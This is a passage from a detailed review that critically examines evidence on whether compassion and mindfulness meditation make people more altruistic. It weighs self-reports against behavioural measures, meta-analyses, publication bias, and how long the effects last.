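| Perspective (understanding minds) | No significant effect | 0.36 |

Only the compassion module significantly raised altruism. Böckler and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 when they tested the trainees' own change against zero, and 0.30 when they compared it with the change in the untrained group. If changes follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.30 means that a randomly chosen trainee would improve more than a randomly chosen untrained person about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. No module affected people's willingness to pay for punishment, which fell in every group over the nine months.

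The altruism result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the evidence that compassion training raises altruism is stronger than the evidence that attention training doesn't, because a significant effect for one module and a non-significant effect for another do not show that the two effects differ. Second, the cohort that took Affect in the middle of the programme showed no significant rise in altruism over the full nine months (p = .53). The rise was significant in the two cohorts that took Affect last or on its own. This discrepancy may be due to chance, since the gain during the Affect module itself did not differ significantly between cohorts.

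Self-reported prosociality rose after every module. The increase from the start was 0.23 after three months, 0.53 after six and 0.64 after nine, while the untrained group did not change. Anyone relying on the questionnaires alone would have concluded that breathing exercises make people more helpful and that nine months of training has a medium-to-large effect. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, Singer's 2025 review, says of the project that "it matters what you practice". The altruism score fits that claim, but the type of practice made little difference to the questionnaire results.

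Böckler and colleagues then compared each trainee's change in altruism with their change in self-reported prosociality and found a correlation of −0.02. How much kinder trainees said they had become did not predict whether they had become more generous.

### Could the correlation be misleading?

The self-reports could be accurate even with a correlation of zero. If the compassion module had made everyone more generous by the same amount, and everyone had noticed, average self-reports and average generosity would both have risen without any correlation between individual changes. The group averages are stronger evidence against the questionnaires, since two modules raised self-reports with no clear effect on altruism.

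Measurement error is another possible explanation. Change scores are often unreliable, because subtracting one imperfect score from another removes much of what is stable and keeps the errors. If R is the reliability of a single score and s is the correlation between the scores before and after, then under standard assumptions the reliability of the change is

(R − s) / (1 − s)

The untrained group's results give a rough estimate of how reliably the change in each measure was captured. Over the first three months, their altruism scores correlated at 0.67 and their self-reports at 0.85. The reliability of a single session's scores must be at least about 0.75 for altruism and 0.90 for self-reports, because other pairs of sessions correlated that highly and reliability limits how high such correlations can be. At those lowest values, the reliability of the change is only about 0.24 for altruism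 and 0.33 for self-reports, so even perfectly correlated real changes would appear as a correlation of about 0.28.

With around 220 trainees, though, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.13 in either direction, so the study would very probably have detected 0.28. The highest correlation compatible with the data is about 0.11, which corresponds to a real correlation of about 0.4. Noise could therefore be hiding a moderate link between feeling kinder and acting more generously, but not a close one. The altruism changes were not pure noise either, since they correlated at 0.25 with changes in willingness to pay for punishment. (Both scores come partly from games in which people spend small sums, so some of that may reflect a changed attitude to the money.)

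Böckler and colleagues found no significant correlation between the three scores at any of the four testing sessions, including the one before the first module. People who described themselves as helpful were not noticeably more generous even before training, so it is not surprising that changes in the scores were also unrelated.

### Wanting to look kind

Böckler and colleagues say they cannot rule out social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. They tried to limit demand characteristics by having participants do most of the tests anonymously on a computer, and by having different people teach the courses, collect the data and analyse it.

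They also argue that the untrained group controls for demand characteristics because it took the same tests. That group does control for the effect of repeating the tests, but its members had not spent months in a programme meant to improve them, so they had much less reason to think they should have become kinder.

Comparing the modules is more informative. If trainees had only wanted to please the researchers, and had been willing to pay to do so, altruism should have risen after all three modules. It rose significantly only after Affect. But Affect also taught people to wish strangers well, so its participants had the clearest hint about which choices the researchers hoped to see. Demand characteristics could therefore explain part of the altruism result too, though they are a more plausible explanation for the questionnaire results, because participants could give flattering answers without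 paying anything.

If meditation itself changes people, those who practise more should generally change more. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) examined 22 programmes in loving-kindness, compassion and related meditations. More than half of the reported associations between practice and outcomes were significant in only five programmes. The review also mentions a discussion group on loving-kindness that changed people's attitudes towards themselves without any meditation. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the ideas and from being in a group. The evidence is weak, because the studies measured practice time inaccurately and rarely varied it experimentally.

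### Believing that one is kind

People may also come to believe they are kinder than they really are. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because they aren't trying to impress anyone.

Jochen Gebauer, a psychologist at the University of Mannheim, and his colleagues tested whether yoga and meditation inflate the ego, although many people expect these practices to quiet it. They started from the principle that practising any skill makes it more central to a person's identity, and that people overrate themselves on whatever is central to their identity. Their data, published as *Data from the paper* (Gebauer, 2018), come from two experiments. In one, 93 yoga students rated themselves over 15 weeks, 246 times after a class and 231 times without having practised. In the other, 162 meditators rated themselves over four weeks.

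After yoga, the students had higher self-esteem and rated themselves as better at yoga than their classmates. They also scored higher on communal narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own good influence on the world. Self-enhancement was also higher after meditators listened to a loving-kindness recording, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*. Each person was compared with themselves, and a student's real standing among classmates does not rise after each class, so the increase is hard to explain as accurate self-knowledge.

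In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2021) registered their plans in advance, then repeated both experiments in Canada with 97 yoga students and 300 university students. Self-enhancement rose again. They did not clearly replicate the evidence that it rose because the practice had become central to people's identity, although an analysis of the old and new data together supported that explanation. FORRT's *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The evidence that practice makes people think better of themselves is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

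Self-enhancement could explain why self-reported helpfulness rose after ReSource's attention course. Yoga classes consist mainly of postures, breathing and relaxation, yet they raised people's opinion of the good they do. However, Gebauer's participants rated themselves soon after practising, when a good mood could lift every rating, and they could probably guess why they were being asked again. ReSource participants filled in their questionnaires at home, at any time during a five-week period. For self-enhancement to explain their scores, it would have to last well beyond the end of a session, and neither pair of experiments tested whether it does.

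### Could the questionnaires be picking up something real?

The games may also have been too narrow to detect a real change. One questionnaire covers availability for volunteer work, and another covers feeling protective when someone is taken advantage of. A person could become more patient with their children and more attentive to colleagues, and report this accurately, without giving more money to an anonymous player. Böckler and colleagues treat self-reported prosociality as a distinct component of prosociality. Checking whether the reports are true would require observing people in some other way.

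In *Intensive Meditation Training Influences Emotional Responses to Suffering*, Rosenberg, Zanesco and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators to a three-month retreat in Colorado or to a waiting list. Retreat participants spent almost six hours a day on solitary attention practice and about 40 minutes on loving-kindness, compassion and related exercises. Before and after the retreat, both groups watched film scenes of violence and its victims while a hidden camera recorded their faces. Coders then noted each facial muscle movement. An expression counted as sadness only if the inner ends of the eyebrows rose, which few people can do accurately on purpose.

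After the retreat, about half of the trainees showed sadness, compared with about a fifth of the controls, so the odds of showing it were nearly four times as high among the trainees. The trainees also showed less anger, contempt and disgust. Yet the groups did not differ reliably in the emotions they reported, including sympathy. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that both groups, who had meditated for 13 years on average, knew what they were supposed to feel and reported it. After the Presence and Perspective modules, by contrast, self-reports improved but altruism did not.

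Among the trainees, people who reported more sympathy also showed more sadness and less anger, contempt and disgust. In the control group, reported sympathy was unrelated to sadness, and people who reported more of it showed more of the hostile expressions. Training may therefore have made the self-reports more accurate, or the retreat may have changed how openly people expressed sympathy they already felt.

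This is useful evidence that an effect can appear where self-reports show none, but it has weaknesses. Two of the three coders knew who had been on the retreat, although coding muscle movements rather than emotions reduces the risk of bias. The groups also watched different films before and after the retreat, so any difference in how they react to war footage may have existed from the start. And Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure helping. A sad face at most suggests that someone might help, and anger at the sight of injured children is not obviously less compassionate than sadness.

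Another approach is to ask people about specific acts soon after they happen. Hooria Jazaieri and colleagues contacted 51 adults twice a day for nine weeks during a compassion cultivation course. They asked whether people had done anything caring for themselves or for someone else, according to *Does Mind-Wandering Make You Less Caring?*, a Mindful article by one of the researchers. Caring for others could mean letting someone go ahead in a queue, smiling at a stranger or listening carefully to a friend. These are still self-reports, but people are less likely to be wrong about whether they let somebody go first this morning than about whether they are considerate.

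According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, caring acts towards oneself increased over the course, but caring acts towards others did not. This doesn't support the idea that questionnaires detect everyday kindness that the games miss, but it isn't strong evidence against it either. The study had no control group, and if a smile counts as a caring act, many people could have answered yes on most days before the course began, leaving little room for improvement.

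James Doty, a co-author who directed the Stanford centre for compassion research, gave a more favourable account of the study to Stanford News (2015), saying that the training increased caring behaviour "not only towards others but towards oneself". The data do link meditation indirectly to care for others. On days when participants meditated, their minds wandered less to unpleasant things, and less of that kind of mind-wandering went with more care for others. But this link could exist even if the course did not increase care for others, because people may meditate on days when they are already calm and have time for someone else.

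## How much of the effect survives strict controls and repeat studies?

Apart from the ReSource Project, the experiments described so far compared groups of a few dozen people at most, and in groups that small, chance can easily create an apparent effect or hide a real one. Meta-analyses reduce this problem by averaging the results of many studies and giving larger ones more weight. Three meta-analyses of meditation and prosocial outcomes found average effects of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. In the one that counted only behaviour, the average falls to about 0.3 after a correction for missing studies, and it is close to zero for giving money away.

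### Three averages

*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* pooled 16 randomised trials with healthy adults and found an average correlation of 0.26 between being in the meditation group and doing better on the outcome. When the two groups are equal in size, a correlation r converts to an effect size d by

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

which gives 0.54. Meditation had a clear effect on compassion and empathy, but not on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. The reviewers also graded the quality of the research, counting a study as strong if it met six of seven criteria, such as an active control group and a teacher from outside the research team. They rated 61 percent of the studies weak and none strong.

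*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation on Empathy* (Luberto, Shinday and colleagues, 2018) covered 26 trials with 1,714 people. It found an effect of 0.40 on self-reported emotions and 0.45 on observed behaviour. The two teams searched for studies within a year of each other and found effects of similar size. They differ mainly over how far to trust the studies, as Luberto and colleagues judged that many of the trials they reviewed had a low risk of bias.

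In *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?*, Berry, Hoerr and colleagues (2020) excluded every course that taught loving-kindness, compassion or ethics, to limit demand characteristics. To reduce self-report bias, they counted only what people did, not their questionnaire answers. The average effect across 29 samples and 3,100 people was 0.43. This is the best protected against bias of the three averages, but it is only indirect evidence about compassion training.

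| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | Average effect | Against active controls | Against passive controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* | Any meditation; questionnaires and behavioural tests | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Luberto and colleagues | Mostly compassion and loving-kindness meditation; self-reports and observed behaviour | 0.40 and 0.45 | "small to medium" | not given separately |
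| Berry and colleagues | Mindfulness without ethics; observed behaviour only | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

### Does the effect vanish against an active control?

A passive control group does nothing or waits for a place on the course, while an active one does another activity that takes time and attention. If meditation helped only because people enjoyed a weekly class, the effect should disappear when meditators are compared with an active control group. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* concluded that compassion rose relative to passive controls but not active ones.

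That conclusion isn't supported, because the correlation was nearly the same in studies with active controls (0.37) and passive controls (0.36). The estimate for active controls was less precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.78, just including zero, while the interval for passive controls starts at 0.20. (The article prints the upper end of the second interval as 0.79, but an interval centred on 0.36 that starts at 0.20 should end near 0.52.) The reviewers' test for a difference between the two kinds of study corresponds to p = 0.94, which is almost no evidence of a difference. The studies with active controls were too few or too varied to settle whether the effect on compassion is large or absent.

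A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, either here or for ReSource's attention module. In the same meta-analysis, the effect on all outcomes combined was significant with both kinds of control.

The evidence is somewhat better for the reviewers' other conclusion, that compassion rose only when a co-author of the study taught the course. The correlation was 0.42 with such a teacher and 0.26 without, but the difference is not significant (p is about 0.10). Berry and colleagues found a gap in the same direction, 0.61 against 0.41, which wasn't significant either. In nearly all the studies in the first meta-analysis where a person taught the course, that person was a co-author, and most of the other studies used recordings or written instructions. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a committed researcher from the effect of having a teacher in the room.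 Berry and colleagues found no clear difference between live teaching and recordings, so if the gap is real, the researcher's involvement is the more likely explanation.

A more basic problem is that the compassion studies often used a self-compassion scale as their main outcome, as *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* reports. This scale asks how kindly people treat themselves, and people can become much kinder to themselves without doing anything for others. The correlation for compassion was 0.43 on questionnaires of all kinds and 0.27 on behavioural tests, which included measures of reaction time as well as acts of help.

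### Comforting a stranger and giving money away

In Berry and colleagues' analysis, the effect varied greatly by type of behaviour. It was 0.55 for compassionate helping, such as offering a seat or consoling someone, and 0.03 (interval −0.16 to 0.22) for generosity, which mostly meant donations and money games.

That gap fits the suspicion that training changes what people do when helping requires little. In nine of the 13 samples on compassionate helping, the measure was a comforting message to a stranger, usually an email to someone whom others had just excluded. Writing such an email takes a few minutes and no money. Seven of the 13 samples also came from Berry's own research group. Those samples still count as evidence, especially since four of them were unpublished and so weren't selected by journals that prefer positive results. But the most reliable finding in the meta-analysis depends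 heavily on one laboratory and one task.

The result for generosity may instead reflect sample size. Only three of the 29 samples had more than 200 people, and all three were tested for generosity, with effects of −0.14, −0.03 and 0.16. So it is unclear whether mindfulness fails to make people generous or whether large studies tend to find small effects whatever they measure. A large study of comforting messages, or of giving up a seat, would help show which explanation is right.

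The largest of the three, by Chen and Jordan, had 414 participants in the comparison that Berry and colleagues used. Mindfulness training did not raise charitable donations in that experiment, but mindfulness combined with instruction in ethics did. Compassion courses always include some such instruction, so they might raise donations even if attention training alone does not. They might also work simply by exposing people to the language of compassion. Berry and colleagues describe an experiment in which hearing or reading the language of loving-kindness, without the practice, made people more sensitive to others' imagined pain.

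Most of these studies also tested people right after a single session (72% of the samples had only one). With almost all the longer courses, the test came a day or more later. The average effect was similar, 0.44 for single sessions and 0.41 for longer courses, but the second figure comes from only eight samples and is no longer significant if a single study is left out. The largest effect among those eight is 1.16, from the waiting-room experiment by Lim and colleagues. Converting the numbers of people who gave up their seats in the usual way gives only about 0.7, so the average for longer courses is probably somewhat too high.

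### When the control group changes

An active control is not necessarily a stricter comparison than a passive one, since the reappraisal training in Weng's experiment may itself have reduced giving. In Berry's data the effect was, if anything, larger against active controls than against passive ones, and it varied with what the control group did. Berry and colleagues point out that a study with both kinds of control can reveal whether the control activity itself changed the outcome, but only 28 percent of their studies had both.

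The clearest example is the four-week programme in which participants imagined a suffering person as a small child. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation*, randomly assigned 57 adults to three groups. All three used a smartphone-style app and heard one true story of a suffering person each day. The compassion group meditated on that person for about 20 minutes. The placebo group used a saltwater nasal spray labelled as oxytocin, which the researchers said would increase compassion. The familiarity group only listened to the stories.

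The placebo is a clever way to control for demand characteristics. Participants can tell what a compassion course is for, so Ashar and colleagues made the purpose equally obvious to the placebo group by telling them that the study was about the effect of oxytocin on compassion and donations. Before the programme, the placebo group expected nearly as much improvement as the compassion group, and at the end all but one of them believed that the spray had contained oxytocin.

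Before and after the four weeks, participants heard 24 stories and decided for each one how much of their own earnings, up to $100, to donate to a charity helping the person in the story. The researchers carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random. Because real money was at stake, this is one of the more demanding tests of costly helping in this literature.

| Group | Average donation before | Average donation after | Change (g) |
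|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion meditation | $17.90 | $19.62 | 0.19 |
| Placebo spray | $24.97 | $20.74 | −0.27 |
| Familiarity | $25.63 | $19.18 | −0.67 |

Only the familiarity group's fall in giving was statistically significant. The compassion group had a large advantage over that group (g = 0.89), but mainly because the familiarity group gave less. *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others* reports a smaller advantage over the placebo group, 0.48, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.97. With about 20 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting only an effect of around 0.9 or larger, so we can't tell from this comparison whether compassion training does better than a placebo.

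By the end, all three groups were donating almost the same amount, but the compassion group had started lower by chance. People who happen to score low or high on one occasion tend to score closer to the average on the next. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that this regression to the mean may have exaggerated the effect, and they recommend balancing the groups on donations before training starts. However, people whose feelings towards the sufferers had warmed also tended to increase their donations (r = 0.38), which regression alone would not obviously produce.

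Ashar and colleagues think that repeated exposure to suffering may have dulled the familiarity group's response, and that meditation may protect against this. If so, it would matter to nurses and others who see suffering every day. But the trial was not designed to test this explanation, and participants may also just give less when asked a second time about the same 24 people. The training increased tender feelings and related judgements more than the placebo did (d = 0.75), and feelings again changed more than donations.

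Psychologists have tried other ways to match the expectations of control and meditation groups. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* describes a made-up meditation technique with a 71-page manual explaining its benefits. A research assistant who did not know it was a placebo lectured participants on these benefits. The participants then sat in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thought about whatever they liked. This design leads both the teacher and the participants to expect a benefit, which an ordinary control activity such as a nature video or a time-management course probably does not.

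### How small studies inflate an effect

Suppose that the true effect of training on helping is 0.30. That is close to ReSource's estimate for its compassion module, and to Berry's estimate for mindfulness against active controls after a correction for missing studies (0.31). The number of people needed in each group to detect an effect of size d is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold, p below .05 in a two-sided test. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold if the effect is real. For d = 0.30, the required sample is about 175 people per group.

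The Zurich experiment had groups of 27 and 32 people. With groups that small, a comparison of scores after training is significant only if the difference is slightly larger than 0.5 standard deviations. If the true effect is 0.30, a study will find a significant difference only about 21 percent of the time, and it will always overestimate the effect when it does. These significant results will average about 0.66, more than twice the true effect. If journals publish mainly significant results, the effect will look medium to large in the literature even if all the researchers reported their results honestly.

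Testing people before the training as well as after it reduces the number of participants a study needs, because the analysis can account for some of the differences that already existed between them. If scores correlate at 0.67 between sessions, as altruism scores did in ReSource's untrained group, about 96 people per group would be enough, which is far more than any of the four founding experiments had.

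Several signs suggest that this kind of inflation has happened. In Berry's data, effects shrink by about 0.2 for every additional hundred participants. A standard correction, which estimates how many small studies with weak results are missing and fills them in, adds six studies and lowers the average effect from 0.43 to 0.32. Berry and colleagues also checked whether the significant p-values included many very small ones, which a real effect produces and selective reporting of chance results does not. They found enough to conclude that selective reporting alone can't explain the results. But they estimated the studies' average power at 31 percent, with a margin from 8 to 62 percent, and concluded that about 31 percent of the studies would most likely replicate.

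The correction is rough, since small studies may find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as more intensive teaching. The evidence also conflicts on whether bias is concentrated in studies with weak controls. *Do mindfulness-based programmes improve the cognitive skills, behaviour and mental health*, a meta-analysis of trials with children and adolescents, found signs of publication bias for social behaviour in trials with passive controls and none in trials with active ones. But Berry and colleagues found that the correction considerably lowered the effect against active controls and hardly changed the effect against passive ones.

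Researchers can also introduce bias when they describe their results. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* found that almost half of the studies it reviewed reported "marginally significant" findings, with p-values between .06 and .14. One study called a p-value of .069 marginally significant for a result that favoured meditation, then on the next page called the same value "not significant" for a result that did not. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, makes this harder, but none of the studies in Berry's meta-analysis had been preregistered.

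Later experiments using the waiting-room test found smaller effects than the first two, but in the same direction, which is encouraging. Berry and colleagues list four experiments in which mindfulness trainees had a chance to offer their seat. The two published experiments described earlier had effects of 0.63 and 1.16. A further one by Condon, with 35 people, found 0.27. An unpublished one with 75 people, which used sham mindfulness as the control and also counted help given to the experimenter, found 0.49.

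### Newer and stricter trials

More researchers now register their plans, but many samples are still small. *Effects of brief mindfulness meditation on compassion and personal distress* (Górska and Holas, 2025) was a preregistered test of a single short session. *Assessing the effect of Loving-Kindness Meditation on pain and social well-being* (Young, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) was a registered comparison of loving-kindness meditation with muscle relaxation, a well-matched control, in 69 people. With groups of about 35, a trial has 80 percent power to detect only effects of about 0.67 standard deviations or more. *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices* (Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander, 2025) measured donations and volunteering, which are closer to helping that requires sacrifice, but divided 67 participants among two courses and a control group.

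A larger experiment did find an effect on choices with real money. *A Week of Meditation Boosts Prosociality* (Bousselmi, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 students who meditated for 45 minutes on five consecutive days with 91 who listened once to a 45-minute talk about early humans. The same outside instructor led both groups. The meditators made more altruistic choices when dividing money and returned more to people who had trusted them with it. In hypothetical scenarios, they discriminated less against Black people, but no less against smokers or people with facial scars.

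But the groups may have differed from the start. Bousselmi and colleagues ran the meditation group first and then invited new people for the control group. The meditators had to be free for five days in a row, and the 16 who missed any session never took the tests. Students who attend on all five days may be more cooperative than average, even without the meditation. The two groups were similar in age, gender and field of study, but they could still have differed in cooperativeness. The tests also came immediately after the last session, and the sessions included loving-kindness exercises, so the result may reflect a temporary state. The experiment was not preregistered.

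Two trials with more careful designs found much less of an effect. In one, researchers at Emory University and the University of Arizona randomly assigned 204 healthy adults to eight weeks of compassion meditation, mindfulness meditation or a health discussion group. Before and after the course, participants wore a small device that recorded short snippets of sound during their day, and research assistants coded the recordings. Bollich and colleagues used the same method to study everyday moral behaviour. It avoids the two main weaknesses in this literature, which are the use of self-ratings of kindness and the use of staged accidents.

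Neither kind of meditation had a reliable effect on the recorded behaviour, on questionnaires or on the body's response to stress. People who engaged more with the course did not benefit more. Researcher hostility is an unlikely explanation, because several members of the team were involved in teaching compassion courses. But the recorder picks up only audible behaviour, and there may be few occasions for serious help on an ordinary day. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 68 people per group, its chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 was between 40 and 65 percent, depending on how stable the measures were.

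The other trial tested whether meditation has any effect beyond that of thinking about kindness. *Is the Mind More Powerful Than the Heart?* reports a preregistered comparison of loving-kindness meditation (58 people), reflection on the same ideas (53) and a waiting list (92). Mind & Life's announcement of the grant that funded the trial, *Transforming habits from the heart*, gives the prediction that both trained groups would become more altruistic and less aggressive, but that only the meditators would show less unconscious aggressiveness.

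Across ten outcomes and two trained groups, only seven of the 20 comparisons favoured training. Chance alone would produce about one, so the training probably had some effect. Meditation raised positive mood and self-reported compassion. Reflection also raised self-reported compassion, improved attitudes towards others, increased willingness to help and reduced aggressive behaviour. Neither group showed less unconscious aggression or donated more to charity. But the control group was on a waiting list, so some of these results could have arisen because participants responded as they thought the researchers wanted.

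For the meditators, the chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 on donations was about the same as in the trial with the recorders. So neither null result shows that compassion training has no effect on behaviour. But both results are hard to reconcile with effects of 0.6 or more, like those in the early experiments, at least if those effects should extend to donations and daily life.

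## How long do the effects on people last?

Most experiments on compassion training test people within days of the last exercise and never again, so they can't show how long the effects last. The few follow-ups suggest that self-reported kindness declines slowly over a year. Researchers know very little about whether people continue to help others more after the training ends. The best evidence of a lasting change comes from a programme without any meditation, which gave children from disadvantaged families a mentor.

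### Tests that come soon after training

In the founding experiments, participants played the Zurich game two to five days after their course, and the redistribution game minutes after their last exercise. Few other studies waited longer. In Zeng and colleagues' review of meditation practice, only six programmes tested people again, four weeks to 15 months later. None of the programmes that used a behavioural task repeated it at a later follow-up. The study of the three-month retreat in Colorado compared people's facial responses before and after the retreat, so it doesn't show whether months of intensive practice have a longer-lasting effect.

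In the ReSource Project, one cohort finished the compassion module three months before the final tests, so those tests are close to a follow-up of behaviour. This cohort's altruism did not rise significantly over the whole programme. The gain may have faded once the compassion exercises stopped, even though participants were still practising another kind of meditation, but the result could also be due to chance.

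### Which kinds of empathy last?

The largest synthesis, *Categories of training to improve empathy* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), combined 110 studies of all kinds of empathy training and distinguished four types of empathy. Roughly, affective empathy is sharing another person's feelings, cognitive empathy is understanding them, motivational empathy is caring about the person's welfare, and behavioural empathy is responding through action. Many studies used composite measures that mix these types.

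| Kind of empathy | Samples | Effect of training | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective | 32 | Small | No |
| Cognitive | 44 | Moderate | No |
| Motivational | 39 | Small | Yes |
| Behavioural | 39 | Moderate | Yes |
| Composite | 91 | Robust | It shrank over time |

Helpful behaviour that outlasts stronger feelings for others suggests that people learned a skill or a habit, such as how to respond to someone in distress. If training worked by making people feel more for others, the behaviour should fade along with the feelings.

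However, the sample counts are totals for each kind of empathy. Only studies that tested people again later can show how long effects last, so the claims about lasting effects presumably rest on fewer than 39 samples each. With few follow-ups, an effect may also appear to have faded only because the later estimate is imprecise.

The lasting gains in behaviour may also have little to do with meditation. Wu and colleagues grouped training by whether it works on the person who empathises, the person they empathise with, or the relationship between the two. Training that worked on the relationship was the most effective for every kind of empathy, while the other two approaches improved only cognitive and composite empathy. Solitary meditation seems to belong with training that works on the person who empathises. If it does, the synthesis gives little reason to expect meditation to change behaviour,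 let alone for long.

### A year after a school course

The largest follow-up of a compassion course is *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, a trial with 876 adolescents in four Chinese secondary schools. It randomly assigned 34 classes to eight weeks of either compassion or relaxation lessons. The students then answered questions about their helpfulness, their moral reasoning and how important being moral was to them. The compassion group scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than the relaxation group at the end of the course, 0.38 higher three months later and 0.28 higher after a year.

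If an advantage shrinks by the same proportion every month, its size after t months is

A(t) = A(0) × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life, the time it takes to lose half of the advantage. A fall from 0.44 to 0.28 in twelve months gives a half-life of about 18 months. That is slow for a course with six hours of lessons. But the rate is uncertain, because the trial's two main statistical models disagree about it. One implies that the advantage shrank by 37 percent over the year, and the other by only about 7 percent.

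By the final test, 40 percent of the students had dropped out. The advantage remained significant even assuming the missing students did worse than their earlier answers predicted, though it fell to about 0.18 under the most pessimistic version of that assumption.

It is less clear what lasted. The students reported on themselves, and the questions resembled the lessons. In week 7, for example, the compassion classes discussed moral dilemmas, and the test scored the reasons students gave for their choices in moral scenarios. The compassion students may have kept some of their advantage because they remembered which reasons sounded better.

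### A score that kept growing

James Kirby, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, and his colleagues reported that the effect of compassion training grew after the seminar in one trial. They randomly assigned 102 parents to a waiting list or a two-hour seminar in compassion-focused therapy, which uses exercises such as imagining oneself as a deeply compassionate person. Participants could keep practising with recordings. Before and after the seminar, they placed 30 people, animals, plants and places in circles of moral concern, for a total score between 0 and 90.

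The seminar group's average rose from 55.5 to 61.0 after two weeks and to 74.3 after three months. The first rise was significantly larger than the change in the waiting-list group. In *Study reveals lasting impact of compassion training on moral expansiveness*, Dolan (2024) presented the later rise as evidence that the effect had strengthened over time.

But the researchers did not test the waiting-list group at three months, so about 13 points of the 19-point rise have no comparison, and other influences in those months could have contributed. The parents may also have started to use the scale differently, since they were seeing it for the third time and had thought about compassion in between. Their scores rose for all ten categories, from family members to murderers and plants, as would happen if they had simply become more willing to choose the inner circles.

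The measures of compassion don't support a growing effect either. After two weeks, the parents' self-reported compassion for others had not risen relative to the waiting list, and changes in compassion did not predict their later moral concern. The only measure that predicted it was how helpful they had found the main exercise, and people who liked the seminar might well rate both the exercise and their moral concern higher. Placing a coral reef in the inner circle also requires no sacrifice, and Kirby told Dolan that it would have been great to include a behavioural measure. In the ReSource Project, self-reported kindness also kept growing, but people who reported more growth did not become more generous.

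### Why might an effect fade?

There are three plausible explanations for fading, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | When the effect should fade | What should preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| A passing mood wears off | Within hours or days of a session | Another session soon afterwards |
| People stop practising | Gradually, in those who stop | Continued practice |
| People return to unchanged surroundings | Gradually, even in those who still practise | A change in their family, school or workplace |

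Some evidence supports the mood explanation. Zeng and colleagues found that outcomes were more often related to recent or daily practice than to total practice over a course. In one trial with back-pain patients, for example, more loving-kindness meditation on a given day was associated with less pain that day and less anger the next. Laboratory studies of single sessions tested people within 20 minutes of meditating, so they don't show how long the mood lasts. But a passing mood can't explain why the Chinese students still answered differently a year after their course.

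The most direct evidence on what happens when people stop practicing comes from a study by Michael Cohn and Barbara Fredrickson, which Zeng and colleagues review. Fifteen months after a loving-kindness course, they reached 95 of the original 139 participants, 33 of whom were still meditating in some form. The group had kept its earlier gains in areas such as well-being and social support, and those who had stopped meditating had kept as much as those who had continued.

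This result counts against the idea that the benefits depend on continued practice, but it is limited. The gains concerned participants' own lives, and the course had not increased how often they felt compassion. The people on the waiting list had taken the course by then, so there was no untrained group to compare with. Participants also chose whether to keep practicing, and those whose mood had improved early in the course were more likely to do so.

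A smaller trial with 71 students gives mixed evidence for the practice explanation. Loving-kindness training raised self-compassion and compassionate love compared with a waiting list, but eight weeks later the advantage was no longer significant. Average practice fell from 29 to 15 minutes a week over the same period, but students who practised more did not have better scores.

The Zurich data are also mixed. Leiberg and colleagues found only weak evidence that participants who practised more also helped more. Most of the women in that experiment also watched films of people in distress, and how much they had practised was unrelated to their emotional or brain responses to the films.

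If people practise more when a course is going well for them, benefits and practice should be correlated even if practice has no effect. The lack of correlation in many studies is therefore stronger evidence against an effect of practice. But none of the courses that Zeng and colleagues reviewed lasted longer than eight weekly sessions, so differences in practice were small compared with those between a beginner and a monk. In Yutong Sun's Chinese trial, students recorded about 12 minutes of practice on five days a week during the course, but these records don't show who kept practising afterwards. Sun proposes adding booster sessions to test whether the decline comes from reduced practice.

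Studies of compassion courses provide even less information about the surroundings people return to. The Chinese trial taught whole classes, so each student stayed among classmates who had taken the same lessons. That could have slowed the decline, but the trial had no students who took the course without their classmates to compare them with. A better test would change a person's social environment directly.

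### A year with a mentor

In *The Formation of Prosociality*, Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018) studied children aged seven to nine in Bonn and Cologne. From 590 families with a low income, little education or a single parent, they randomly selected 212 for Baloo and You, a German mentoring programme. The other 378 families served as the control group. The mentors were volunteers, mostly university students, who usually spent one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting a museum or just talking. The mentoring lasted nine months on average and totalled about 92 hours.

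Kosse and colleagues combined three equally weighted measures of prosociality. In the first, children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and other children, including some in an African country who could not live with their parents. The researchers delivered the other children's share through charities. In the second, the children answered questions about how much they trusted people. In the third, mothers rated how considerate and helpful their children were.

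After the programme, children in the group offered a mentor scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group. This average includes the quarter of children for whom the programme found no mentor, and the estimated effect on those who had one is 0.40. The effect was significant in the sharing games alone, but not in the mothers' ratings alone. Demand characteristics are less of a problem here than in most meditation studies, because the mentors did not know what the researchers would measure and the interviewers did not know which children had been offered mentors.

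Two years after the mentoring ended, the mentored group's advantage on the combined score was still 0.22 standard deviations. The small decline could easily be due to chance. The combined score does not show whether the effect on sharing alone lasted.

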